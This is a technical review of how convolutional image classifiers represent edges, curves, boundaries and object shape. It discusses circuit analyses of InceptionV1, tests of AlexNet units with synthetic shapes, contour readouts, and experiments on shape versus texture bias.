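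Fifteen units in mixed3a, called high-low frequency detectors, respond where an area with brightness changes over very short distances (high spatial frequency) meets an area with only gradual changes (low spatial frequency). For example, a camera focused on a bird usually blurs the leaves behind it, so the feathers contain high frequencies and the leaves contain only low ones.

All fifteen detectors take their strongest weights from the same two sets of units in the layer below, conv2d2. One set responds to fine textures, and the other responds to smooth or slowly varying ones. On one side of its receptive field, a detector has positive weights from the fine-texture units and negative weights from the smooth units. On the other side, the signs are reversed. Each detector has this pattern at a different angle, and together they cover the full circle.

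A simplified version of the calculation has two positions, left and right. At each position, a fine texture gives 1 on the fine-texture map and 0 on the smooth map, and a smooth surface gives the reverse. The detector's weights for the fine-texture map are +1 on the left and −1 on the right. For the smooth map, they are −1 on the left and +1 on the right.

| Left side | Right side | From the fine-texture map | From the smooth map | Sum |
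|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Smooth | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fine | Fine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth | Smooth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth | Fine | −1 | −1 | −2 (0 after ReLU) |

This is essentially an edge filter that works on maps of texture instead of brightness, so it can mark boundaries that a brightness filter misses. (*High-Low Frequency Detectors* even notes that some of the weights resemble the Sobel filter, a classic edge filter.)

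Half of the sum in the first row comes from the smooth side. In a typical photograph, that side is the background, so the unit responds to the contrast between the object and what is behind it. If the leaves behind the bird were in focus and as finely textured as the feathers, the response would largely disappear, even though the bird was the same. These detectors have receptive fields 43 pixels wide, so they could in principle respond about 20 pixels outside an outline.

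The researchers checked this reading of the weights in several ways. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which summarises a large table of weights with a few patterns, recovered one fine-texture group and one smooth group. When the researchers showed these groups artificial wave patterns, the responses depended on how fine the waves were and hardly at all on their angle. They also tested the detectors with fine waves on one side and coarse waves on the other, and each detector responded most strongly to a limited range of angles.

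Some weights didn't fit the expected pattern. One conv2d2 unit already responds to a contrast between two textures, so the researchers expected it to contribute along the line where the textures meet, but it contributed mostly to the fine-texture side. The fine-texture group also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which are unrelated to frequency.

High-low frequency detectors often respond at object boundaries, but they can also respond where there is no boundary. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* includes photographs in which they respond to the line between the brushed metal and the shiny screen of a music player, and to the text of a watermark. Neither separates an object from its background. The label "object boundary" would be wrong for these units, even if most of their responses in ordinary photographs fell on boundaries. Animals may have similar cells, since Neuroscience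 News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains* describes mouse neurons with one high-frequency part and one low-frequency part.

### Curves assembled from smaller curves

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different angle. They respond more strongly when the colours on the two sides of the curve differ. The researchers chose them to test whether individual units have a meaning, because the detectors are more complicated than edge filters but still close enough to the image that researchers can follow every step.

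The network builds curve detectors in stages. It combines Gabor filters into detectors for rough lines, and combines those into detectors for clearer lines and small curves. The curve detectors in mixed3b then combine these to detect longer curves. Olah and colleagues illustrate the last step with the weights from one early curve unit to one full curve detector at the same angle. In this five-by-five grid of weights, the positive weights lie along a curve, and the weights around them are negative or close to zero. The full detector therefore adds up evidence for a small piece of curve at roughly the right angle at each point along its path.

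Early curve units at the opposite angle have negative weights along the same path, so a curve bending the other way suppresses the detector. If the early unit and the full detector differ slightly in angle, the positive weights are often stronger along the part of the path where the two align. This pattern rotates with the detector's angle. After understanding one detector, the researchers could largely predict the weights of the other nine.

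Curve detectors respond partially to straight edges within a narrow range of angles, because a straight edge matches part of a curve. Their visualisations also contain short lines that run across the curve, inwards and outwards, which researchers call combing. Combing might help detect wheel spokes and the marks around a clock, or it might be a side effect of how the network builds curves. Either way, details just inside and outside an object's outline can also affect a curve detector's response to that outline.

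One of the researchers labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the best-studied curve detector. The detector is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. When it was strongly active, the image nearly always contained a curve at the angle the detector responds to. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total activation.

The researchers attribute much of the large remainder to subtle curves that the labeller missed, because visualisations of what activated the unit in those images contained curves. This argument is somewhat circular. The visualisations combine the preferred patterns of units in the layer below, and many of those units detect curves or lines, so the visualisations could look curved even if the photograph did not. The strong responses are much better evidence that the unit detects curves.

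In the most demanding test, the researchers built the detectors without training, since if they understood the algorithm, they should be able to write it themselves. They wrote a short Python program that filled in the weights of an artificial network layer by layer, from Gabor filters up to curve detectors. The network has around 50,000 weights and, according to Olah, reimplements hundreds of units over five layers.

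*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares artificial curve detectors with the trained ones using drawings of curves with different radii and angles, and reports that over this range the artificial units "approximate the natural ones". However, the artificial units are less robust to changes in colour and texture. The replica shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to produce the main behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the trained network does nothing else, because the replica would match even if the network also used these units in ways the drawings did not reveal.

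### From outlines to objects

The circuits that connect edge detectors to boundary detectors continue into units that respond to objects. This is a mechanical reason to count some edge responses as part of an object feature. High-low frequency detectors mainly pass their responses to boundary units. Of the 20 units in mixed3b with the largest total weights from these detectors, eight help detect boundaries of some kind. Others respond to shapes such as bumps, lines and curves.

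One of these boundary units, number 345, responds to vertical boundaries. It receives input from high-low frequency detectors, edge units, colour-contrast units and units that respond where lines end, with positive weights arranged along a vertical line. Several of these cues usually occur together at the side of an object. A shadow or a stripe may produce an edge without the others, so a unit that adds up several cues can separate boundaries from other edges better than an edge filter can.

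Unit 345 gets positive input from high-low frequency detectors that respond to fine texture on the left of a line and from those that respond to it on the right. Adding these inputs makes the unit a more reliable boundary detector, but it removes the information about which side was textured. A later unit that received only this map would have no information about which side the object was on. It would also need other inputs, such as from units that respond to fur or eyes.

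A lack of response from boundary units can also be evidence that a surface continues. Some units in mixed3b have negative weights from high-low frequency detectors at places where the preferred shape should have no boundary, so a boundary there lowers their response. An object unit can therefore depend on outlines being present in some places and absent in others.

From mixed4a onwards, high-low frequency detectors contribute indirectly to units for more complex object shapes. The photographs that activate one unit in mixed4a show the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, and the researchers concluded that it responds to a circle tilted away from the viewer. At first, the unit looks like a curve detector with odd additional responses at two other angles. The rim is most of what it detects, so calling it a cup unit and ignoring its edge responses would leave out nearly all of the feature.

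Other object units depend more on parts and their arrangement. In mixed4c, a car unit has positive weights from wheel units at the bottom of its input window and from car-window units at the top. The network detects dog heads with two parallel circuits, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each suppresses the other over several layers, and a later unit adds the two together, much as complex Gabor units add opposite edges. The weights alone could not establish that the network relied on the unit for a right-facing head and neck, but Olah reports that when the researchers removed that unit, the network misclassified animals facing right.

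Connections from boundary units to object units show that outlines can contribute to an object unit's response, but not how much. In a photograph of a dog, a later dog unit may get most of its activation from fur and eyes, even if it also has large weights from boundary units. Removing the boundary units and measuring how far the dog unit's response falls would test their contribution more directly. Unit 345 helps to detect many kinds of object, so it is not a dog feature even when it responds to the outline of a dog. If there is a dog feature, it is the later unit that combines that outline with other evidence about dogs.

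### Features that single units miss

The ten curve detectors do not cover all angles equally well. Units that respond to curves at two angles fill some of the gaps, but it isn't obvious whether such a unit represents a double curve or just mixes two single curves.

Olah and colleagues call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They suspect that networks develop such units because sharing them saves space. For example, the car unit in mixed4c responds only to cars, but the next layer spreads its response over several units that respond mainly to dogs. The researchers call this superposition. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

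Units that respond to several unrelated things make it harder to compare a unit's activation map with an object. A "dog unit" that also responds to cars may be active along the outline of a car in the background, which would look like boundary spread from the dog. Such units also make circuits harder to interpret. If two connected units each respond to five unrelated things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

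Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tried to separate such mixtures with sparse autoencoders. At each position in the image, a layer produces a list of numbers, one per unit, which we can call x. The autoencoder learns to approximate this list as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant list, each d is a direction (a fixed combination of units), and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises large values of f, so that only a few directions are active at a time. There are two to eight times as many directions as units, depending on the layer, which allows a mixed unit to contribute to several separate features. Gorton trained the autoencoders on 5 billion lists of activations from all five early layers. In mixed3b she used only the part with kernels five positions wide, where most of the curve detectors are.

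Some of the resulting directions closely matched known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at several of the angles that no single unit detected, when Gorton tested them with the same kind of drawn curves that the Circuits group had used. A search limited to single units had missed these directions because each was spread across more than one unit.

A double-curve unit in mixed3b split mainly into three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. The maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose, which fits her explanation. But the penalty changes only the autoencoder, not the network it was trained on, so the trend doesn't show that later layers treat the two curves separately. The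 weights into those layers would be better evidence.

Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to object boundaries, and more strongly when one side is fur. The autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary feature and a feature for boundaries with fur, both at the same angle. Someone who studied only the unit might call it an animal detector that responds most strongly at outlines, or a boundary detector with a slight bias toward fur. If Gorton is right, both descriptions are partly correct, and each describes a different direction in the same layer.

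She calls the study a very early report and says it presents examples without trying to show systematically that they are typical. The examples show that sparse autoencoders can uncover edge and boundary features that people miss when looking at units one at a time, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

### Doubts about reading circuits

Most of this evidence comes from a single network, InceptionV1, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about other networks is anecdotal. They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet. The evidence is strongest for high-low frequency detectors, which appear between 29% and 33% of the way through AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, close to their position in InceptionV1. Their weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3 also divide into a fine-texture group and a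 smooth group. AlexNet trained on scenes has a few candidate detectors too. Networks trained on ordinary photographs probably often learn this feature, but there is much less evidence that they learn the same object circuits.

A unit called an "edge detector" does not necessarily respond to every edge at its preferred orientation. Le and Kayal studied VGG and ResNet models and concluded that standard CNNs do not reliably capture edges independently of colour. They attribute part of the networks' poor performance on negative and colour-shifted images to this. The Circuits group, by contrast, describes InceptionV1's curve detectors as largely unaffected by colour. Both findings can be true, because a unit may tolerate many colour changes in drawn curves and still fail Le and Kayal's test with random colours. The curve detectors also sit several layers into InceptionV1, and deeper units did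 better on that test.

The researchers also chose which units to study closely. The ten curve detectors and fifteen high-low frequency detectors make up about 2% of the units in the first five layers. According to Olah's slides, about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units are well understood, including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, about a quarter of the later units are well understood, and the later units are the most likely to respond to whole objects. The unexplained units may also differ from the rest, for example by being more polysemantic.

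Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits are small but open to disproof, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. They also offer seven lines of evidence for the curve detectors, including visualisations, photographs, drawn curves, incoming and outgoing weights, and a replica of the detectors. These methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it hard to argue that the units actually detect clocks or something else that tends to involve curves. The researchers accept that the units could also respond to some rare second trigger. With the drawn curves, they found that tiny changes in angle or radius can alter a unit's response by several standard deviations, so even a well-understood unit can be erratic.

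Reading weights also requires some simplification. In the layers with these detectors, InceptionV1 first compresses its inputs into fewer channels and then applies the larger kernel. The researchers multiply the two sets of weights, which ignores the ReLU between them. They also focus on the strongest connections, although each unit has many smaller ones that nobody has explained and that could matter together.

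*Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, a conference abstract, emphasises inhibition from surrounding features and disputes the account in which a rabbit detector consists of ear and eye detectors, an eye of curves and a curve of line segments. The Circuits findings partly support this view, since curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors both depend heavily on negative weights. Such weights could make an object unit's response depend on what is absent around the object as well as on the parts that are present, and a visualisation of the pattern that activates the unit most might not make this obvious.

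## Responses to synthetic shapes, and contours read out from features

Tracing circuits weight by weight is slow, and the Circuits researchers studied only a small share of InceptionV1's units this closely. A faster method is to show every unit in a network the same simple shapes and record which shapes activate it, as neuroscientists do with brain cells. Another option is to train a small program, called a readout, to predict from the network's feature maps alone where people would draw outlines. Unlike the shape tests, which examine units one at a time, a readout can combine all the feature maps in a layer.

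### White shapes on a black background

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, used a test from research on V4, a region midway along the visual pathway of monkeys. Many V4 neurons respond to a certain curvature at a certain place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. The researchers showed AlexNet the 362 images that an earlier study had shown to monkeys. The images show 51 simple closed shapes in white on black, each at up to eight rotations. At 32 pixels, the shapes fit inside the receptive field of every unit from the second convolutional layer onwards.

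They then fitted each unit's responses with a formula from the V4 research. For a piece of outline with curvature c, at angle a around the shape's centre, the formula gives

exp(−(c − c₀)² / 2s²) × exp(−(a − a₀)² / 2t²)

Curvature runs from −1 for a sharp hollow to +1 for a sharp point. The values c₀ and a₀ are the curvature and angle that activate the unit most, and s and t are its tolerances. For unit 113 in the second layer, the best fit was a sharp point (c₀ = 1) at the upper left (a₀ = 135°), with tolerances of 0.39 in curvature and 23° in angle. A sharp point at that angle scores 1. The same point 46° further round scores 0.14, and a straight piece of outline at the upper left scores 0.04. Over all the shapes, the correlation between the fitted and actual responses was 0.78.

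Besides goodness of fit, Pospisil and colleagues measured whether each unit responded to much the same shapes when they appeared elsewhere in its receptive field, as V4 neurons do. They ranked the units by how close they came to a perfect score of 1 on both measures. They set no cutoff for calling a unit V4-like, so they report distributions for each layer rather than counts.

The curvature fit improved only modestly with depth. From the second layer onwards, the median unit fitted slightly better than the median V4 neuron before correction for noise in the brain recordings, and slightly worse after it. Tolerance to shifts increased much more with depth, but only the fifth convolutional layer and the three fully connected layers after it had medians close to or above V4's. The best unit, in the second-to-last layer, scored 0.77 for curvature fit and 0.91 for shift tolerance.

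Much of this curvature tuning comes from training. In a copy of the network with random weights, only about 14% of units had a curvature fit above 0.5, and none reached the upper range of the trained network. Shuffling each unit's responses among the shapes brought 99% of the fits below 0.07, so the formula does not fit arbitrary responses well.

Unit 113 shows why the test with shifted shapes matters. With the shapes 13 pixels left of centre, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but the correlation with its responses to the centred shapes was close to zero, so it was responding to different shapes. This makes sense if the unit responds to a small pattern at a fixed place in its receptive field, because moving a shape brings a different part of the outline to that place. In that case, "upper left of the object" is the wrong description, even with a correlation of 0.78.

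Pospisil and colleagues confirmed this with photographs. They searched 50,000 of them for the patches that most excited the ten best-scoring units in each layer, and used deconvolution to see which parts of each patch mattered. Unit 113 responded most to lines at one angle. Another unit in the second layer responded as strongly to the patterns on a bedspread and a chair cushion as to the border of an object.

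In the third to fifth layers, the patches more often contained object borders. One unit responded to the lower edges of pale objects, particularly dogs' paws, and another to pointed tops such as wolf ears and steeples. A fifth-layer unit responded to the rounded tops of white dogs' heads, with some contribution from the eyes. The edge responses of these units are plausibly part of an object feature.

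These units respond to more than outlines, however. The shapes were solid white, so they changed the brightness of the interior as well as adding an outline, and the paw unit's response fell most for dark regions. Pospisil and colleagues expect that black shapes on white would have revealed more units that respond to dark objects. Testing with bare outlines would help separate the response to the contour from the response to the interior.

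In the fully connected layers, the outline is only part of what activates a unit. For the best-scoring units in the second to fourth layers, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape. It produced four to five times the response in the next-to-last layers and more than eight times in the last, where each unit stands for one class. Among the shapes, the unit for "red wolf" still responded most to those with points at the top, but a white shape lacks the fur, colour and surroundings in a photograph of a wolf.

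### Boundaries between sharp and blurred regions

A change in blur can also mark an object's outline, as with the bird in front of out-of-focus leaves. Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, looked for units in AlexNet that respond to blur. They used the same 362 shapes at seven levels of blur, for a total of 2,534 images.

For each unit, they found the blur level that produced its highest response to any shape. A unit met the looser criterion if this level was intermediate and its average response there exceeded its averages for the sharpest and the most blurred shapes. It met the stricter criterion if that average also exceeded its highest response to any single shape at either extreme. In the second layer, 28 of the 256 units (11%) met the looser criterion and seven (2.7%) met the stricter one. In the third layer, 11%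 of units met the stricter criterion, and in the fourth, 9% did.

Entezari and Bair then tested the second-layer units on about 36 million patches of photographs. Of the seven strict units, only one was clearly a blur-contrast boundary unit, meaning that it responded to a boundary between a sharp region and a blurred one. It responded most to patches with a blurred or blank area at the lower left and fine texture at the upper right, and least to the reverse. Several more units of this kind met the looser criterion. But when the researchers looked at the preferred patches of all 256 units, they judged that 36 (14%) were mainly of this kind and another 16 (6%) partly so.

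The synthetic shapes did not reveal most of these units because the blur was uniform within each image. If a unit responds to sharp detail on one side and blur on the other, blurring the whole image raises one part of its response and lowers the other. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 combine texture in the same way, and they make up 6% of their layer. The higher share reported for AlexNet is hard to compare with this because it depends on two people's judgement of what the patches had in common.

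Some of the other strict units could mislead anyone measuring boundary spread. Three of them responded to blurred regions, and nearly all of their top patches came from the out-of-focus part of a photograph with a sharp object elsewhere in it. In a picture of a bird against a blurred background, such a unit would be active in the area around the bird. This might look like a response to the bird that had spread past its outline, but the unit would still be active there if someone removed the bird and left the blur.

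### Telling edges from noise

These tests used white or grey shapes, so they did not show whether a unit would respond to the same edge in other colours. Le and Kayal used edges in random colours and gave a geometric proof that a single unit cannot separate edges of all colours from noise. The difference in average brightness between the two halves of a small patch, measured separately for red, green and blue, gives three numbers that place the patch as a point in three-dimensional space. Noise patches have differences close to zero, so their points form a cluster in the middle. Edge patches have large positive or negative differences, so their points surround the cluster. A single unit can only divide this space with a flat plane, and no flat plane separates a cluster from the points that surround it.

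Only a minority of units in VGG-16's early layers detect edges regardless of colour. The best units in the third layer scored high, but the best in the second layer scored only 60% to 63%. Of all the units tested, 60.9% did better than chance at some angle, but just 18.0% reached 75% accuracy. Many showed no clear preference for any angle.

The exact figures need some caution. Le and Kayal write that the network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but the caption of their results table names CIFAR-10, a much smaller collection of tiny pictures. The best scores mostly fell again in the fourth and fifth layers, but this may only be because the 5-by-5 patches were too small for the units' receptive fields.

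### Drawing contours from a classifier's features

A readout can find boundary information that no single unit represents. In *DeepEdge*, Bertasius, Shi and Torresani (2014) built one on AlexNet without changing the weights it had learned for classification. They used the Canny detector to find candidate edge points in a photograph. Around each point they cut out patches of three sizes, added the full image as a fourth, resized each to AlexNet's input size, and collected the responses near the centre of all five convolutional layers. They then trained a small network to predict from these responses whether people had marked the point as a contour, and what fraction of them had.

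The negative examples were Canny points that nobody had marked, so the readout had to learn to distinguish the edges people consider boundaries from other edges. In a photograph of zebras, it gave the stripes a much lower probability than the animals' outlines. A classifier trained only to name objects had therefore developed features that help separate outlines from other edges.

The photographs came from BSDS500, a collection of 500 images in which several people had drawn the contours. The usual score is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of predicted contour points that people had drawn, and recall R is the share of drawn contours that the program found. The same threshold is used for all images. DeepEdge scored 0.753, matching the best earlier method. The table lists the scores when the readout used only one layer, along with the researchers' description of selected feature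 maps.

| AlexNet layer | Score | What the feature maps show |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.66 | Low-level information |
| Second | 0.71 | Edges at particular angles |
| Third | 0.74 | Typical object shapes |
| Fourth | 0.74 | Outlines of whole objects |
| Fifth | 0.73 | Parts of objects |
| All five | 0.75 | |

Bertasius and colleagues conclude that knowledge of objects helps to find contours. That is plausible, but the deeper layers also have larger receptive fields, which may be enough to detect that a stripe is one of many. Applying the same readout to an untrained AlexNet, whose receptive fields are just as large, would help to separate the two explanations.

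A year later, *High-for-Low and Low-for-High* (Bertasius, Shi and Torresani, 2015), by the same researchers, used a deeper network from the VGG family. It took candidate points from another edge detector and recorded one response per point from each of the network's 5,504 feature maps. The score rose to 0.77. About 30% of the contours in BSDS500 came from only one or two people. When the researchers counted only the contours that every annotator had drawn, the score was 0.65, but other methods' scores dropped too.

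They also fitted a simple weighted sum of the features to find out which ones mattered, and many of the largest weights were in the deepest layers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the last two groups of layers contain 4,096 of the network's 5,504 feature maps. About 74% of the largest weights would fall there even if they were spread at random.

In *Convolutional Oriented Boundaries*, Maninis, Pont-Tuset and colleagues (2016) also started from classification networks, but trained them further on human-drawn contours. Their system came close to human performance on BSDS500. On PASCAL Context, a larger dataset whose boundaries separate categories rather than parts of one object, it scored 0.737 with ResNet-50 and 0.705 with a VGG network. It also predicted the angle of a contour more accurately than the brightness gradients that earlier methods used. Because the extra training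 changed the networks' weights, these results show what such networks can learn about contours, but much less about what they had learned from classification alone.

These benchmark scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between layers is still useful because it concerns how the features are arranged.

### The right edges in the wrong place

Shallow layers locate edges precisely but respond to every kind of edge. Deep layers are better at distinguishing an object's outline from its markings, but their maps are coarse. When Maninis and colleagues combined the outputs of different layers, the version without the deepest layers placed contours more accurately, and the version without the shallowest layers had fewer false contours.

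The earlier systems scored well with deep layers partly because they worked around the coarse grid. DeepEdge ran the network separately for each candidate point, with the point in the centre of the patch. *High-for-Low* enlarged the whole photograph instead, for example to 1,100 pixels across. For a photograph 500 pixels wide, this reduces the distance between neighbouring positions in the last group of layers from 16 original pixels to about seven, and shortens the reach of each position by the same factor. A concept map made at the normal input size has neither advantage.

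Bertasius and colleagues ran into the same problem when labelling each contour with the object it belonged to. They used a second network that marks which class each pixel belongs to. Its output was poorly localised, so they took the highest value in a 9-by-9-pixel square around each contour point instead of the value at the point itself. This suggests that class responses can miss the outline by several pixels, though it doesn't show whether they fall short of it or spread beyond it.

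DeepEdge also hints that responses spread sideways from contours. It scored 0.74 using the response at the centre of each small neighbourhood and 0.69 using the maximum over the neighbourhood. Spreading would explain the lower score, because the maximum would be high for points near a contour as well as for points on it. But the maximum would also pick up a perfectly placed response to a different edge nearby, so the lower score does not prove that responses spread.

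Accurate contours from a readout also do not prove that the underlying features respond only on the object. In the eight-pixel example, the filter [-1, 0, 1] responds equally at pixel 4, in the background, and pixel 5, on the object. A readout that marks a pixel only if both it and its left-hand neighbour are active would mark pixel 5 alone. This is the first pixel of the object, but half of the response the readout used was in the background.

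These two systems made predictions only at candidate points, all of which lay on edges. They never tested a patch of smooth wall 20 pixels from a dog, for example, so their scores don't measure how active the features are there. Measuring boundary spread requires the response at every pixel and an exact mask of the object.

### From decoding to use

When a readout succeeds, the information is present in the features, but the network may not use it. In the position experiments, for example, a readout could recover a horizontal ramp from networks trained only to classify objects. The same caution applies to contours, especially if the readout is powerful enough to compute contours that are only implicit in the features.

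*A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025) used a simpler readout, a weighted sum of a layer's responses, and tested an untrained network, which DeepEdge did not. Each image contained 256 small striped patches. In half of the images, 12 of the patches lined up along a hidden path, and in the other half the same 12 had random angles. Guessing which kind an image was would be right 50% of the time. The readout's accuracy stayed below 60% at every layer of an untrained AlexNet and reached at most 68% on an AlexNet trained to classify photographs. When the researchers trained the whole network on the task, accuracy reached 94.3%.

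So classification training had produced only a little of the contour information that the architecture can hold. This is a good reason not to assume that an ordinary classifier has the abilities of a network like that of Maninis and colleagues. The hidden paths are a hard test, however, because they have gaps and lack the difference in colour or texture usually found across a real object's outline.

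The result also matters for tests with isolated shapes, because a unit that responds to a white disc on black may behave differently when other contours surround the disc. Pospisil and colleagues found a unit in the third layer that responds to circles near the centre of its receptive field, but responds less when other circular outlines enter from the sides. Its response to a single disc would poorly predict its response to an orange in a crate of oranges.

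Altering images gives some evidence of whether a network uses the edges it detects. Le and Kayal trained a small VGG network on CIFAR-10, and its second layer contained units that could tell edges from noise with 84.8% accuracy. A negative inverts every colour but leaves all the edges in place, yet the network's accuracy fell from 82.8% on ordinary pictures to 32.7% on negatives. They then replaced the first layer with units that measure the size of a change in each colour and ignore its direction. This lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures to 77.5% but raised it on negatives to 76.3%. The original network must have relied heavily on colour or on the direction of change, although it may also have used the positions of edges. Testing whether a network can recognise an object from its outline alone requires a different experiment, with drawings.

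A more direct approach is to disable the units and see what the network can no longer do. *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos* does this with PredNet, a network trained to predict the next frame of a video. Many of PredNet's units respond differently depending on which side of a border belongs to the object, information that a plain edge filter lacks. Disabling these units showed that they contribute to the network's predictions. *Border ownership signals emerge in an artificial neural network* reports that the units respond this way whichever side is brighter, and that the signal is stronger in deeper layers.

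PredNet has a different task from an image classifier, so this does not show that AlexNet relies on its outline units. But the same experiment would work on AlexNet. Pospisil and colleagues suggest that the unit for wolf ears and steeples may help AlexNet distinguish dog breeds with pointed ears from those without. If so, removing the unit should make the network confuse those breeds more often.

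## Classifying outlines, silhouettes and retextured objects

A network can have units that respond to edges, curves and boundaries and still recognise dogs mainly by their fur. To test whether it uses outlines, researchers alter a picture and check whether the network still classifies it correctly. They have done this in several ways since 2018, and two of the resulting papers have contradictory titles.

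### Five experiments with altered objects

Baker, Lu and colleagues ran the most varied early tests, reported in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). They showed altered pictures to AlexNet and VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16. Both networks had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories but had not trained on pictures like these. The table shows how often the right label was among VGG-19's five most probable answers.

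| Pictures | Number | Right label in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 40 | 8 |
| Glass figurines | 20 | 2 |
| Outline drawings | 40 | 2 |
| Black silhouettes on white | 40 | 20 |
| The same silhouettes, red on white | 40 | 9 |
| The same silhouettes, white on black | 40 | 7 |
| The same silhouettes, outline only | 40 | 3 |
| Silhouettes with their parts rearranged | 6 | 5 |
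| Silhouettes with a saw-toothed outline | 6 | 0 |

In the first experiment, Baker and colleagues filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of something else, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape in five pictures, the texture in four and neither in the other 31. It gave the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's label for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects, but for only three of the 20 animals. The researchers suggest several reasons for this difference. An animal's outline changes with its pose, a sofa can have almost any pattern, and tools and instruments tend to have distinctive small parts, such as the claw of a hammer.

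The second experiment used photographs of 20 glass figurines. Neither network's first choice was ever right, and VGG-19's top five included the correct label for only two figurines, a grand piano and a shark. Many of the wrong answers were glass or metal kitchenware, such as a water jug. VGG-19 also missed all five of the additional glass pianos it was tested on. But these pictures lack the usual fur or paint and also contain misleading evidence, because glass has a strong appearance of its own.

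Outline drawings avoid that problem because they are white both inside and outside the line. In the third experiment, neither network's first choice was right for any of the 40 drawings. VGG-19's two successes were lower-ranked choices for a beer bottle and a coffee mug, for which the researchers accepted "wine bottle" and "cup". "Envelope" was in the top five for 19 of the drawings, perhaps because envelopes are white with thin black marks.

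Baker and colleagues also report that VGG-19 gave the correct label a probability below 0.1%, which they treat as chance, for 28 of the 40 drawings. This is weaker evidence of chance performance than it sounds, because a label can fall below 0.1% and still rank above most others. For example, if a network gives 50% to one label, the other 999 average 0.05%. The correct label's average rank was 328 for the drawings and 209 for the retextured silhouettes, compared with about 500 for random guessing. The network may therefore have used some information from the outlines, although other cues, such as the plain background, could also have improved the rank.

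The fourth experiment used the silhouettes from the first, but filled them in solid black. VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for 20 of the 40, and AlexNet for 15. When the researchers kept only the outlines of these silhouettes, the number fell to three. The contours were the same, so the difference must come from how they were drawn.

The filter [-1, 0, 1] from the eight-pixel example illustrates one possible reason. On the left side of a black silhouette, brightness only falls, so the filter gives no response after the ReLU. At a thin black line, brightness falls and then rises again, so the filter responds just inside the line. The same outline therefore activates different units depending on whether it is filled in. A network that fails on line drawings may still use edges, because the drawings contain edges that the photographed object did not have.

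The last experiment tested whether recognition depends on the whole outline or only on pieces of it. The researchers took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised and rearranged their parts, which kept most of the local curves but destroyed the overall shape. The correct label stayed in the network's top five for every object except a shirt, for which it gave "sweatshirt". Ten people who saw the rearranged objects for one second did much worse, naming 23% of them according to the paper's main text and 28% according to its abstract.

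The researchers then cut small teeth into the outlines of the same six silhouettes, keeping their overall shape. People still named them correctly 92% of the time after one second. VGG-19's top five guesses did not include the correct label for any of them. Its answers included poodles and terriers, whose curly fur has a similar ragged edge.

Six silhouettes is a small sample, and the two changes are not exact opposites. The rearranged objects kept fairly large parts intact, while the teeth removed the old edges and added many new ones. Even so, these results would be hard to explain if VGG-19 relied on overall shape. They fit a network that responds strongly to short stretches of contour and only weakly to how those stretches are arranged.

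### Outlines and other edges

Baker and colleagues also propose that these networks do not distinguish an object's bounding contour from any other edge. People usually see the region inside a closed line as an object. The networks have no obvious mechanism for this, so they may treat a stripe, a reflection and the edge of a dog's back alike. This would explain why VGG-19 did better with silhouettes, which contain only the bounding contour, than with glass figurines, which have many internal edges.

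The colour results fit less well. A white silhouette on black has the same bounding contour as a black one on white, and neither has internal edges, but VGG-19 recognised only seven of the white ones. It did little better on red silhouettes, and gave "fire engine" as an answer for a red cannon. Solid colour, and whether the object was darker or lighter than its surroundings, clearly affected the answers too.

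The DeepEdge readout could use AlexNet's features to tell a zebra's outline from its stripes, so Baker and colleagues' hypothesis is more plausible as a claim about classification. The network may give outlines no special weight when it classifies an image. A direct test would weaken the outline in some photographs and equally strong internal edges in others, then compare the loss in accuracy, but none of the five experiments did this.

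### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, found that CNNs recognised silhouettes much less accurately than people did, and did worse still with edge drawings made by the Canny detector. They realised that the networks might have done badly because silhouettes and line drawings look nothing like the photographs used in training. So they built more natural-looking pictures, called cue-conflict images, that each contain evidence for two categories.

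They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. All the networks in the study had classified these originals correctly. A program then combined an object with a texture by a method called style transfer, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image until it meets two targets inside a CNN. One target is that its feature maps resemble those of the object photograph, position by position. The other is that it has nearly the same Gram matrix as the texture picture. Each entry in a Gram matrix is

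G(i, j) = Σ Fᵢ(p) × Fⱼ(p)

where Fᵢ(p) is the response of feature map i at position p, and the sum runs over all positions. The matrix records which features occur together but not where they occur. The result might be a cat with the skin of an elephant, which ResNet-50 labelled "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%.

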